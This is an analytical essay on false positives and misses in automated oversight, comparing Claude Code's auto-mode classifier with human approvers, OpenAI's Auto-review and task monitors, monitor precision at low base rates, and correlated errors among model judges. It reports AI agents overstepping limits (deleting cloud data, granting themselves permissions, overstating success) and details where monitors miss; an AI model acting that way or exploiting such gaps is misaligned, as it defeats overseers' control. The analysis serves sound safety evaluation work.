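To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they knew to be a coding study. The testers didn't know which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how often the testers refused it and how often the classifier blocked the same commands:

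| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

Anthropic also notes that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suspects many do so by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The experiment is much more informative because every command in it should have been refused.

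Auto mode is a gate, so it can make agents more active as well as catch more of what they do wrong. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier 116, so agents would have to attempt about 7.8 times as many dangerous commands before more got past the classifier than used to get past people. This margin is much larger than in the earlier example of a company that automated its approvals, where the new gate only halved the miss rate. But as Willison pointed out, the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

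### Whether activity has grown that much

According to Anthropic, auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests. If dangerous attempts also grew by 25%, about 84% fewer would get through. People would let through about 864 of 1,000 attempts under the old system, while the classifier would let through about 138 of 1,250 under the new one.

Pull requests are a poor measure of actions, though. An agent may take 20 or 2,000 actions to produce one pull request, and an agent that nobody interrupts may try many more approaches before it submits anything. The users who adopted auto mode may also have been more productive before they adopted it.

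Vorwerck's figure seems closer to the break-even point, but it measures time between interruptions, not total work. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with auto mode, and most of that increase presumably comes from removing the prompts. If Claude also did nine times as much work in a day, and the same share of its actions were dangerous, about 15% more dangerous commands would get through than before.

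Growth on that scale is conceivable for some heavy users. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who often runs three or four sessions in parallel and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Someone who went from one session over an eight-hour day to four sessions over sixteen hours would have eight times as many hours of agent work, slightly more than the break-even point. The increase in actual work would be larger still, because the old sessions spent part of their time waiting for approval.

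The check has also become cheaper, because in August Anthropic stopped charging subscribers for the tokens the classifier uses. The larger saving is probably in attention, since spending five seconds on each of 200 prompts would take a user about 17 minutes. Neither article reports how many actions agents took per user before and after the switch, so we can't calculate whether total misses rose or fell. A 7.8-fold increase in actions for the average user seems unlikely, but the evidence doesn't rule it out.

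The danger of each action may also change. Users may give an unattended agent harder tasks with more opportunities to overstep, while newer models may overstep less often.

### How far to trust the comparison

The testers had little reason to be careful, because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a deleted database would not have harmed them. A developer working on their own company's systems might read the prompts more closely. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more attentive.

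The commands were also clearly dangerous, and real cases are often less obvious. When the classifier missed real overstepping, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. On those cases its miss rate was 17%, not 11%. The break-even point depends heavily on both the miss rate and the care that people take:

| Share of dangerous commands a person blocks | Break-even growth if the classifier misses 11% | If it misses 17% |
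|---|---|---|
| 13.6%, as in the study | 7.8-fold | 5.1-fold |
| 50% | 4.5-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 80% | 1.8-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 90% | already worse | already worse |

Auto mode lets through more dangerous commands than a person who blocks 90% of them, even if activity doesn't grow. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action, and still recommends human review for important infrastructure.

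Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It designed the study, used it to announce a new default, and benefits when customers leave agents running longer. But it published the counts behind the percentages and highlighted the unflattering 17% in its earlier article.

An outside test produced much worse figures. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks whose purpose was clear but whose permitted scope was deliberately vague. On the 160 actions that the classifier judged, its false-positive rate was 31.9% and its miss rate was 70.3%. The miss rate rises to 81.0% when harmful actions that the classifier is designed not to check are included. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and Anthropic's to the different workload and don't see the two as contradictory. They didn't test human reviewers, who might also do badly on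 these tasks, so a break-even point can't be calculated.

Anthropic's data from real use favour auto mode, but they cover only a set of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. It found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't show how common such actions were across all sessions. If there had been about 2.6 times as many flagged sessions in auto mode as with manual approval, the number with serious harm would have been the same in both.

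Users also choose the mode to suit the work. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions contain more of the work that could cause serious harm, and auto mode looks safer than it is.

### Users who had already switched the prompts off

Many people weren't reviewing commands at all. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point used that setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

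When users ran agents without permission prompts, every dangerous action went through. Auto mode misses 11% of them, so dangerous attempts would have to grow about ninefold before it let more through than before. There is little reason to expect such growth, because these agents were already running without interruption. For these users, auto mode adds a check where there was none, so any extra errors are false positives, which they didn't have before.

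The effect of auto mode on total errors therefore depends on how its users worked before. People who used to work without prompts get a few unnecessary retries and many fewer misses, but those who used to read every prompt carefully may get more misses, especially if they now run several agents at once. An average over all users can hide any increase in the second group, which probably includes people who work on the most sensitive systems.

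### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI uses a similar gate for Codex, called Auto-review. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a designated folder and run local commands. When it wants to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent approves or denies the request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's own agents:

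| | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex found another way | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, users would have faced 720 prompts instead of three questions. Trębacz and colleagues put the reduction in stops at roughly 200-fold.

In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. If the users were always right, its false-positive rate is 0.9%, more than twice that of auto mode. The true rate may be lower, because people approve some requests that they should refuse. At 0.9%, a task with 200 independent reviews would have an 84% chance of at least one false positive. But if only 720 actions in 10,000 need a review, a task with 200 actions would have about 14 reviews and a 12% chance. To match that 12% while reviewing all 200 actions, OpenAI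 would need a reviewer with a false-positive rate about 14 times lower.

An organisation can thus limit how many errors accumulate by making fewer checks, provided that the sandbox prevents serious harm from the unchecked actions. Auto-review misses some of the harmful requests it does check. In a synthetic test of agents that go too far in pursuing a task, it denied 90.3% of the harmful requests.

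### Watching whole tasks

OpenAI also monitors almost all the work of its internal coding agents with a language model that reads the full record of each task, including the agent's reasoning. In five months this monitor processed tens of millions of records and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or about seven a day. At half an hour per alert, people could review them all in less than four hours a day.

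Alerts at that level are so rare that the monitor must seldom raise false ones. If it processed 20 million records, its false-positive rate would be only about 0.005% even if all 1,000 alerts were wrong. At a rate of 0.4%, it would have raised about 80,000 false alerts, more than 500 a day. The low number of alerts doesn't show how much the monitor missed.

The workload depends on where the company draws the line for human attention. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company took 54,218 past internal tasks, had two of its models redo the last part of each in a simulation, and graded their behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4:

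| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a flag of severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks with a flag of severity 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |

Severity 1 or 2 often means something like overstating success, while severity 3 includes deleting cloud data without asking. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, a million tasks by GPT-6 Astra would require about 105 hours of review for flags at severity 3 and above, and another 22,700 hours for flags at severity 1 and 2.

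Severity 4 is for behaviour that seems to be part of a broader harmful plan. Apart from artificial tests, every severity 4 flag the monitor has raised has been a false positive. The category can still be useful because a warning can be worth reading even when it is probably wrong, as with code-review comments about possible disasters.

A monitor becomes less precise as the agent behaves better. Suppose 20 of the severity-3 flags for each model were false. Precision would then be 73% for GPT-5.6 Sol but 41% for GPT-6 Astra, even with the same monitor, because the newer model did less harm.

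OpenAI has since extended similar monitoring to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". This adds a very large number of checks, and the internal error rates may not apply to work that differs from OpenAI's own.

A monitor that can stop a long task must be especially precise. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that reads the whole task as it develops and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. If the alarm is false, a user at their desk can quickly let the agent continue, but a false alarm at midnight can leave the agent idle until morning. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions.

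### Precision when misbehaviour is rare

Tests of agent monitors usually contain far more misbehaviour than real work does, which makes the monitors look more precise than they would be in use. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on runs by coding agents. In the "rogue" runs, the agent misbehaved, for example by destroying data or giving itself extra permissions. Language models wrote the runs, based on patterns from real incidents. The best monitor, a GPT-4.1-mini model that judged each step, caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean ones.

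Felicia and colleagues calculate a precision of 60% for a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue runs in their larger collection. By Bayes's rule, the same monitor does much worse when rogue runs are rarer:

| Base rate | Rogue runs in 100,000 | Caught | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1% | 8,100 | 7,727 | 5,146 | 60% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 954 | 5,544 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 5,594 | 1.7% |

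If each flag takes ten minutes to review, reviewers would spend about 17 minutes per rogue run found at the highest base rate and about ten hours at the lowest.

Felicia and colleagues consider 8.1% conservative because agents failed more often in other safety tests, but some of those tests were designed to provoke failures. In OpenAI's simulation of ordinary internal work, about 0.1% of tasks were flagged at severity 3 or above. A base rate near 0.1% seems more realistic than 8.1% for serious misbehaviour by a current agent, although these flags are not the same as rogue runs and some may be wrong.

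The 1.7% estimate is rough because the false-positive rate comes from only 108 clean runs, six of which the monitor flagged. The true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%, which would put precision at a base rate of 0.1% between about 0.8% and 3.5%. The monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.06% to get back to 60% precision. Showing that its rate is that low would take nearly 5,000 clean runs without a false flag.

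Longer tasks would reduce precision further. Runs in *StepShield* average about 13 steps. If errors at each step were independent, a 5.6% chance of a false flag over 13 steps would mean about 0.4% per step, and a 200-step run would have a nearly 60% chance of being falsely flagged. If 0.1% of these longer runs were rogue, fewer than one in 500 flagged runs would be rogue.

The cheapest monitor in the comparison, which cost nothing per check, was also one of the least useful. It checked the agent's commands against 847 fixed patterns and caught 86% of the rogue runs. But it also flagged 78% of the clean runs, so its precision was 9% even at the high base rate.

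*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures how much harm a monitor catches while flagging at most 10% of harmless runs, so the results don't depend on how common harmful runs are. This makes monitors easier to compare, but flagging 10% of harmless runs would be far too many in practice. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, only about 1% of the flags would be correct at that rate, even if the monitor caught every harmful run.

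Pramod and colleagues also found that most of the models they tested as monitors flagged 28–48% of runs in which the agent had refused the harmful request. They count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing wrong. A company that wants to find users who attempt misuse might not consider them errors, but one that uses monitors to stop harmful actions would be interrupting agents that had already refused.

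When most alarms are false, reviewers can save time by sorting them. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) proposes learning what safe behaviour looks like from runs that the monitor confidently accepted, then looking for similar runs among its alarms. But the safe runs a monitor accepts may not resemble the safe runs it wrongly flags, so the sorting could work worst on the unusual but harmless tasks that cause many of the false alarms.

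## Counting and limiting total errors

An organisation can easily count its checks and flags, but it doesn't know how many of its judgments were wrong. It has to estimate that number by having people re-examine a sample more carefully than the original check did.

### Counting wrong removals

Meta estimates its "false positive volume", the number of acceptable posts it removes, by having people review a sample of removals for each kind of violation. It multiplies the share of the sample that was wrongly removed by the total number of removals for that violation, then adds up the results.

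Suppose a social network removes posts for two reasons:

| | Removals | Precision | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 9,000,000 | 98% | 180,000 |
| Bullying | 1,000,000 | 70% | 300,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 95.2% | 480,000 |

The overall precision of 95.2% gives the right total only while nine in ten removals are for spam. If removals for bullying triple in the next quarter and the precision of each category stays the same, the network will wrongly remove 1,080,000 posts. Applying the old 95.2% to the new total of 12 million removals would give an estimate of 576,000. A sample with equal numbers of spam and bullying removals would also mislead, because it would put overall precision at 84% and first-quarter false positives at 1.6 million, more than three times the true number.

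When a category has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next larger group. This can hide a high error rate in a small category. If the network removed 50,000 posts in a minor language, 30% of them wrongly, and applied the overall precision of 95.2%, it would count 2,400 false positives instead of 15,000.

The people who judge the samples make mistakes too. Meta sometimes has two people label the same post and a third settle any disagreement. Labelling mistakes distort the count most when precision is high. Suppose 200 of 10,000 sampled spam removals were wrong, and the labellers misjudge 1% of posts in either direction. They will recognise 198 of the wrong removals but also mark 98 correct ones as wrong, for a total of 296, which is 48% too high.

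Meta reports precision as a range, and gives 98% to 99% as an example. In that range, between 1% and 2% of removals are wrong, so for the same number of removals, there would be twice as many false positives at 98% as at 99%.

### What the count leaves out

A sample of removed posts can't reveal misses, because missed posts are still online. To estimate misses, the network has to sample posts that it left up, and harmful ones are rare. If one in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about one. The network can find more by taking more of the sample from posts that its software rated slightly suspicious, then correcting for this in the estimate. It can also plant harmful posts and count how many the software catches, but planted posts may be easier to recognise than real ones.

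Meta also counts every wrong removal equally, whether the post was a joke or an appeal for a missing child. To estimate harm, Meta would have to record the effects of each mistake, such as how long the post was offline or how much income its author lost. The count covers posts rather than accounts, so it doesn't measure wrongful bans. Because the labellers apply Meta's rules, a removal under a badly written rule counts as correct.

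### How low the rate must go

Meta acknowledges that it will make more mistakes if it removes more posts at the same precision. To hold the number of false positives constant, a detector has to become stricter in proportion to the number of checks. If an organisation will accept 500 false positives a month, and nearly all the items it checks are acceptable, the highest false-positive rate it can allow is:

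| Checks a month | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0005% |

At 0.4%, the rate Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode, a monitor would reach 500 false positives after about 125,000 checks.

Showing that a rate is this low takes a lot of evidence. If a detector wrongly flags none of n acceptable items, we can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% therefore takes about 6,000 acceptable items with no false positives. But a detector with a true rate of 0.025%, half the limit, would pass that test only 22% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the organisation would need about 39,000 acceptable items and would have to allow up to 12 false positives.

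Only a flagged item can be a false positive, so people can find the false positives by examining the flagged items instead of all 39,000. If 1% of all the items were harmful and the detector caught 90% of those, it would flag about 365 items. At a minute each, a person could examine them in about six hours. Measuring the miss rate takes far more work, because the misses are among all the items the detector didn't flag.

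Uncertainty about a rate becomes uncertainty about a count. Anthropic measured the 0.4% on 10,000 actions, so it found about 40 false positives. A different sample of the same size could easily have contained 30 or 50. The 95% range depends on the size of the sample:

| Actions in the sample | False positives found | Range for the rate | Range for a million acceptable actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.11–1.02% | 1,100–10,200 |
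| 10,000 | 40 | 0.29–0.54% | 2,900–5,400 |
| 100,000 | 400 | 0.36–0.44% | 3,600–4,400 |

These ranges assume independent errors. If the 40 false positives came in groups of four, the sample would contain only ten separate mistakes, and the range for a million actions would widen to about 1,900 to 7,400. The 10,000 actions also came from Anthropic employees. The classifier may make mistakes more often on other people's work, and a larger sample of employees' actions wouldn't show whether it does.

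### What each remedy changes

A remedy can change the number of items, how many of them the organisation checks, the base rate among those, the false-positive rate or the harm that each mistake does. Applied to the earlier model that checked a million items, 10,000 of them harmful, and with invented but plausible assumptions, the remedies would have these effects:

| Remedy | Quantity it changes | False positives | Misses |
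|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 9,900 | 1,000 |
| Stop checking at a budget of 500 false positives | Number of checks | 500 | 9,545 |
| Raise the threshold for a flag | False-positive rate | 495 | 5,000 |
| Check only the 50,000 riskiest items | Number of checks and base rate | 450 | 5,500 |
| Have another model confirm each flag | False-positive rate | 3,921 | 1,549 |
| Make the first action reversible | Harm per mistake | 9,900 | 1,000 |
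| Halve the number of submissions | Number of items | 4,950 | 500 |

We assume that the higher threshold cuts the false-positive rate to 0.05% while catching half of the harmful items, and that the riskiest 50,000 items contain half of the harmful ones. The two models in the confirmation row share many of their mistakes. We also assume that the limit on submissions removes harmful and acceptable items equally.

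### Budgets and thresholds

An error budget sets the number of mistakes that an organisation will accept in a period. It reduces mistakes only if the organisation acts to stay within it, and stopping the model when the budget runs out is a poor way to do that. In the example, the model would stop after about 50,000 checks, a day and a half into the month, and miss almost everything that came later.

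The organisation can't tell when it has made its 500th false positive, because it doesn't know which flags are false, so it can only limit the total number of flags. Auto mode does this when it stops an agent after too many blocks, whether the blocks were right or wrong. That limits the interruptions in each session, but the total number of wrong blocks still grows with the number of sessions. Pramod and colleagues assume a fixed budget for false positives, but they express it as a rate, so the number of mistakes it allows grows with the number of runs. There seems to be no published case of a company committing to a maximum number of wrong flags a month.

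Raising the threshold is the simplest way to stay within a budget. Meta did this for many removals in 2025, and violent content became somewhat more common. A higher threshold misses more harmful items, and how many more depends on how well the detector separates them from acceptable ones. In Raghav's simulation, the stricter threshold missed most of the leaking calls. An organisation can limit these misses by setting a lower threshold for the most dangerous kinds of harm, as OpenAI's formula for code-review comments implies.

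### Fewer checks

Checking only where harm is common removes the checks that produce the fewest correct flags. If the benefits agency in the earlier example had checked only its 10,000 most suspicious claims, it would have made 99% fewer false positives than by checking every claim, but caught only half as many frauds.

An agency that checks only high-risk claims won't notice if fraud moves to the others. It could check a small random sample of the others each month, which would add a few false positives but show whether the base rate had changed. People in the high-risk group would also bear nearly all the mistakes, which is hard to defend if they are ranked as high-risk because of something like their nationality.

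A charge on each check would let the organisation decide what to check but make it account for the harm to others. In the earlier example, the bank's false positives cost its customers an average of 20 cents per check. If the bank had to pay that amount for every check, it would stop checking the two safest kinds of payment. It would then make 90% fewer false positives and still catch 84% of the frauds that checking everything would catch.

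There is little sign that anyone charges for automated checks in this way, but patent offices charge applicants for adding to examiners' work. Naito recounts that the European Patent Office charges a fee for each claim (a statement of what the patent protects) beyond the fifteenth. After the office introduced such fees in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. At offices that charged for claims but very little for length, descriptions of inventions grew longer for two decades.

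A bank that paid per check might similarly combine twenty questions into one. Paying compensation for each wrong flag instead would avoid this and reward accuracy, but someone would have to establish which flags were wrong.

A firm cap can meet legal resistance. In 2007 the United States Patent and Trademark Office adopted a rule limiting applicants to 25 claims unless they justified more. The rule faced a court challenge, and the office dropped it in 2009.

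### Having another model confirm each flag

Suppose two models each wrongly flag 1% of acceptable items, and the organisation acts only if both flag an item. If their mistakes are independent, they will both wrongly flag 1% of 1%, or one item in 10,000. If they always make the same mistakes, the second model achieves nothing. For cases in between, the chance that both wrongly flag an item is

p² + c × p × (1 − p)

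where p is each model's false-positive rate and c is the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. The same formula gives the chance that both miss a harmful item. In the example with a million items, each model misses 10% of the harmful ones:

| | One model | Two models, independent mistakes | Two models, correlation of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
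| False positives | 9,900 | 99 | 3,921 |
| Misses | 1,000 | 1,900 | 1,549 |

With a correlation of 0.39, the second model removes 60% of the false positives instead of 99%. It also adds fewer misses, because it tends to agree with the first model about harmful items too. If a flag from either model were enough, misses would fall and false positives would rise.

The figure of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. This is the study of nine language models that Hill cites. Each model judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of these, a judge must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, a judge chooses the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled every item, and Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct. The number of independent votes that would carry as much information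 as k judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' mistakes was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. On the other two datasets, the nine models were worth 2.3 and 2.5 independent votes.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 main items. If the models had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When the models agreed unanimously, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, an organisation needs items with known answers to find out which model is best.

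Choosing models from different companies didn't help much. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most similar mistakes of any pair. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike.

Many of Kohli's items are ambiguous, so some of the models' shared "mistakes" may be defensible readings. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were worth only two independent votes on another test with clearer answers, where they chose the better of two responses. People are not fully independent either, as Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth between four and six independent votes.

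The models have since improved, but their mistakes have not become more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two models each erred on 8% of items independently, both would err on about 0.6% of items. At 7.7 times that rate, both would err on about 5%, so requiring a second model to agree would catch fewer than half of the first model's mistakes.

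Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models shared fewer mistakes with weaker, openly available ones. Adding five weaker models to six frontier ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, while the three models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own, so adding judges that make different mistakes is of limited use if they make many more mistakes.

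A panel can still be useful when its judges often repeat each other. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested models that label products for online shops and found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every member. The number of independent votes a panel is equivalent to therefore doesn't by itself determine whether it beats its best member.

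Another way to reduce shared mistakes is to give the checks different information. In Claude Code, one monitor scans the web pages and files an agent reads for hidden malicious instructions. The classifier that approves the agent's actions never receives that material, so text that fools the monitor can't directly fool the classifier. Anthropic therefore expects it to be much harder for an attack to get past both than past either one. The classifier's own two stages receive the same material and differ only in their final instruction, so multiplying their error rates would greatly underestimate how often both are wrong.

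### Reversible first actions

An organisation can make a false positive less harmful by starting with an action that is easy to undo. The monitor that looks for malicious instructions in Claude Code adds a warning to the text instead of blocking it, and the agent reads both. When an agent delegates work to another agent, a classifier reviews what the second agent did, and again a flag only adds a warning to the results. If a flag is wrong, the agent still has the information it needs.

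The drawback is that a correct flag does less good. An agent may ignore the warning, and a fraudulent claimant keeps receiving money while an agency waits for a reply. HMRC now gives child benefit claimants a month to respond before it suspends payments. If it wrote to 10,000 claimants, half of them ineligible, and each received $100 a month, the delay would cost $500,000 in payments to ineligible claimants. It would also spare the 5,000 eligible claimants from losing a month's payment. A month's delay would make the check useless against harms like a deleted database or a leaked password.

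An organisation may also run more checks when it can reverse the resulting actions. If a wrong flag does almost no harm, the organisation has less reason to avoid one, so the number of errors may rise while total harm falls.

### Limits on submissions

When items arrive faster than people can review them, an institution can limit how many it accepts. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, limited each person to two new submissions a month. Boboris (2026) announced the limit in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* and called it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. The site had received 40,363 submissions in September, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and these generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

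The limit did not immediately reduce total submissions. In October arXiv received a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the limit's effect, since submissions vary with the season and might have grown even faster without it.

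The limit affects only people who would have submitted more than two papers, and they can partly avoid it. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to all its authors, so large collaborations can take turns. The limit also delays legitimate work. A scientist with six finished papers and no co-authors would need three months to post them all.

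A limit on each person's submissions doesn't limit the total if more people submit. Naito instead proposes capping total review hours, for example at 100 a week, and leaving unfinished work for later. Reviewers would never have to rush, but the backlog could grow without limit. If submissions needed 120 hours of review each week, the backlog would reach 1,040 hours after a year, and a new submission would wait more than ten weeks.

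Naito would also score submissions by countable features, such as length and number of references, and make people who exceed the limits wait before their work enters the queue. In a simulation with assumed growth rates, this kept work within capacity for a median of three years longer than adding capacity alone. The advantage disappeared in most runs if people learned to evade the scoring within about six years.

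### A before-and-after record

To test whether cheaper checks raise total errors, an organisation would have to record the same quantities before and after the price falls. An invented record for a bank might look like this:

| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Full price of a check | $1.00 | $0.05 |
| Payments | 200,000 | 240,000 |
| Payments checked | 20,000 | 120,000 |
| Base rate among checked payments | 2% | 1% |
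| False-positive rate | 4% | 1.5% |
| False positives | 784 | 1,782 |
| Misses, including unchecked fraud | 1,680 | 1,320 |
| Error count | 2,464 | 3,102 |
| False positives corrected | 400 | 1,500 |
| Average time a wrongly blocked payment is delayed | 5 days | 2 days |
| Total delay from false positives | 3,920 days | 3,564 days |

False positives grew 2.3-fold even though the rate fell by more than half. Some of that growth came from the additional payments, but the bank would have made 1,485 false positives, almost twice as many as before, even if it had still handled 200,000 payments. Total delay fell by 9% because the bank corrected its mistakes faster. Without a record of corrections and delays, the change would have looked worse for customers than it was.

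The price has to include the staff time spent on flags as well as the model call, as Hill recommends. People should estimate both kinds of error by examining random samples of flagged, approved and unchecked payments, without knowing whether a person or a model had judged them. They should apply the same standards in both periods, because a change like Meta's new training for its labellers could easily be mistaken for an effect of the new checks. The bank also has to wait several months before counting misses, since some victims notice a fraud late.

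Even a perfect record wouldn't prove that the lower price caused the extra checks, because a new model usually changes both price and accuracy. The bank could separate the two effects by giving all its branches the new model but charging different prices. If it charged 20 randomly chosen branches $1 a check and another 20 branches 5 cents, any systematic difference in the number of checks would be due to price. The branches would have to pay from budgets they cared about, or they might ignore the charge.

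Naito suggests planting known errors in reviewers' work to find out when a heavier load makes them less careful. The bank could do the same with flagged payments and compare branches that get many flags with branches that get few. That would show whether the extra checks had made its staff worse at recognising real fraud.

The bank should also decide how to weigh the two kinds of error before it sees the results, because afterwards it could choose a weight that makes the new system look like either a success or a failure. In the invented record, the new system makes 998 more false positives and 360 fewer misses. If each false positive does as much harm as before, total harm has fallen only if a miss is at least 2.8 times as bad as a false positive.
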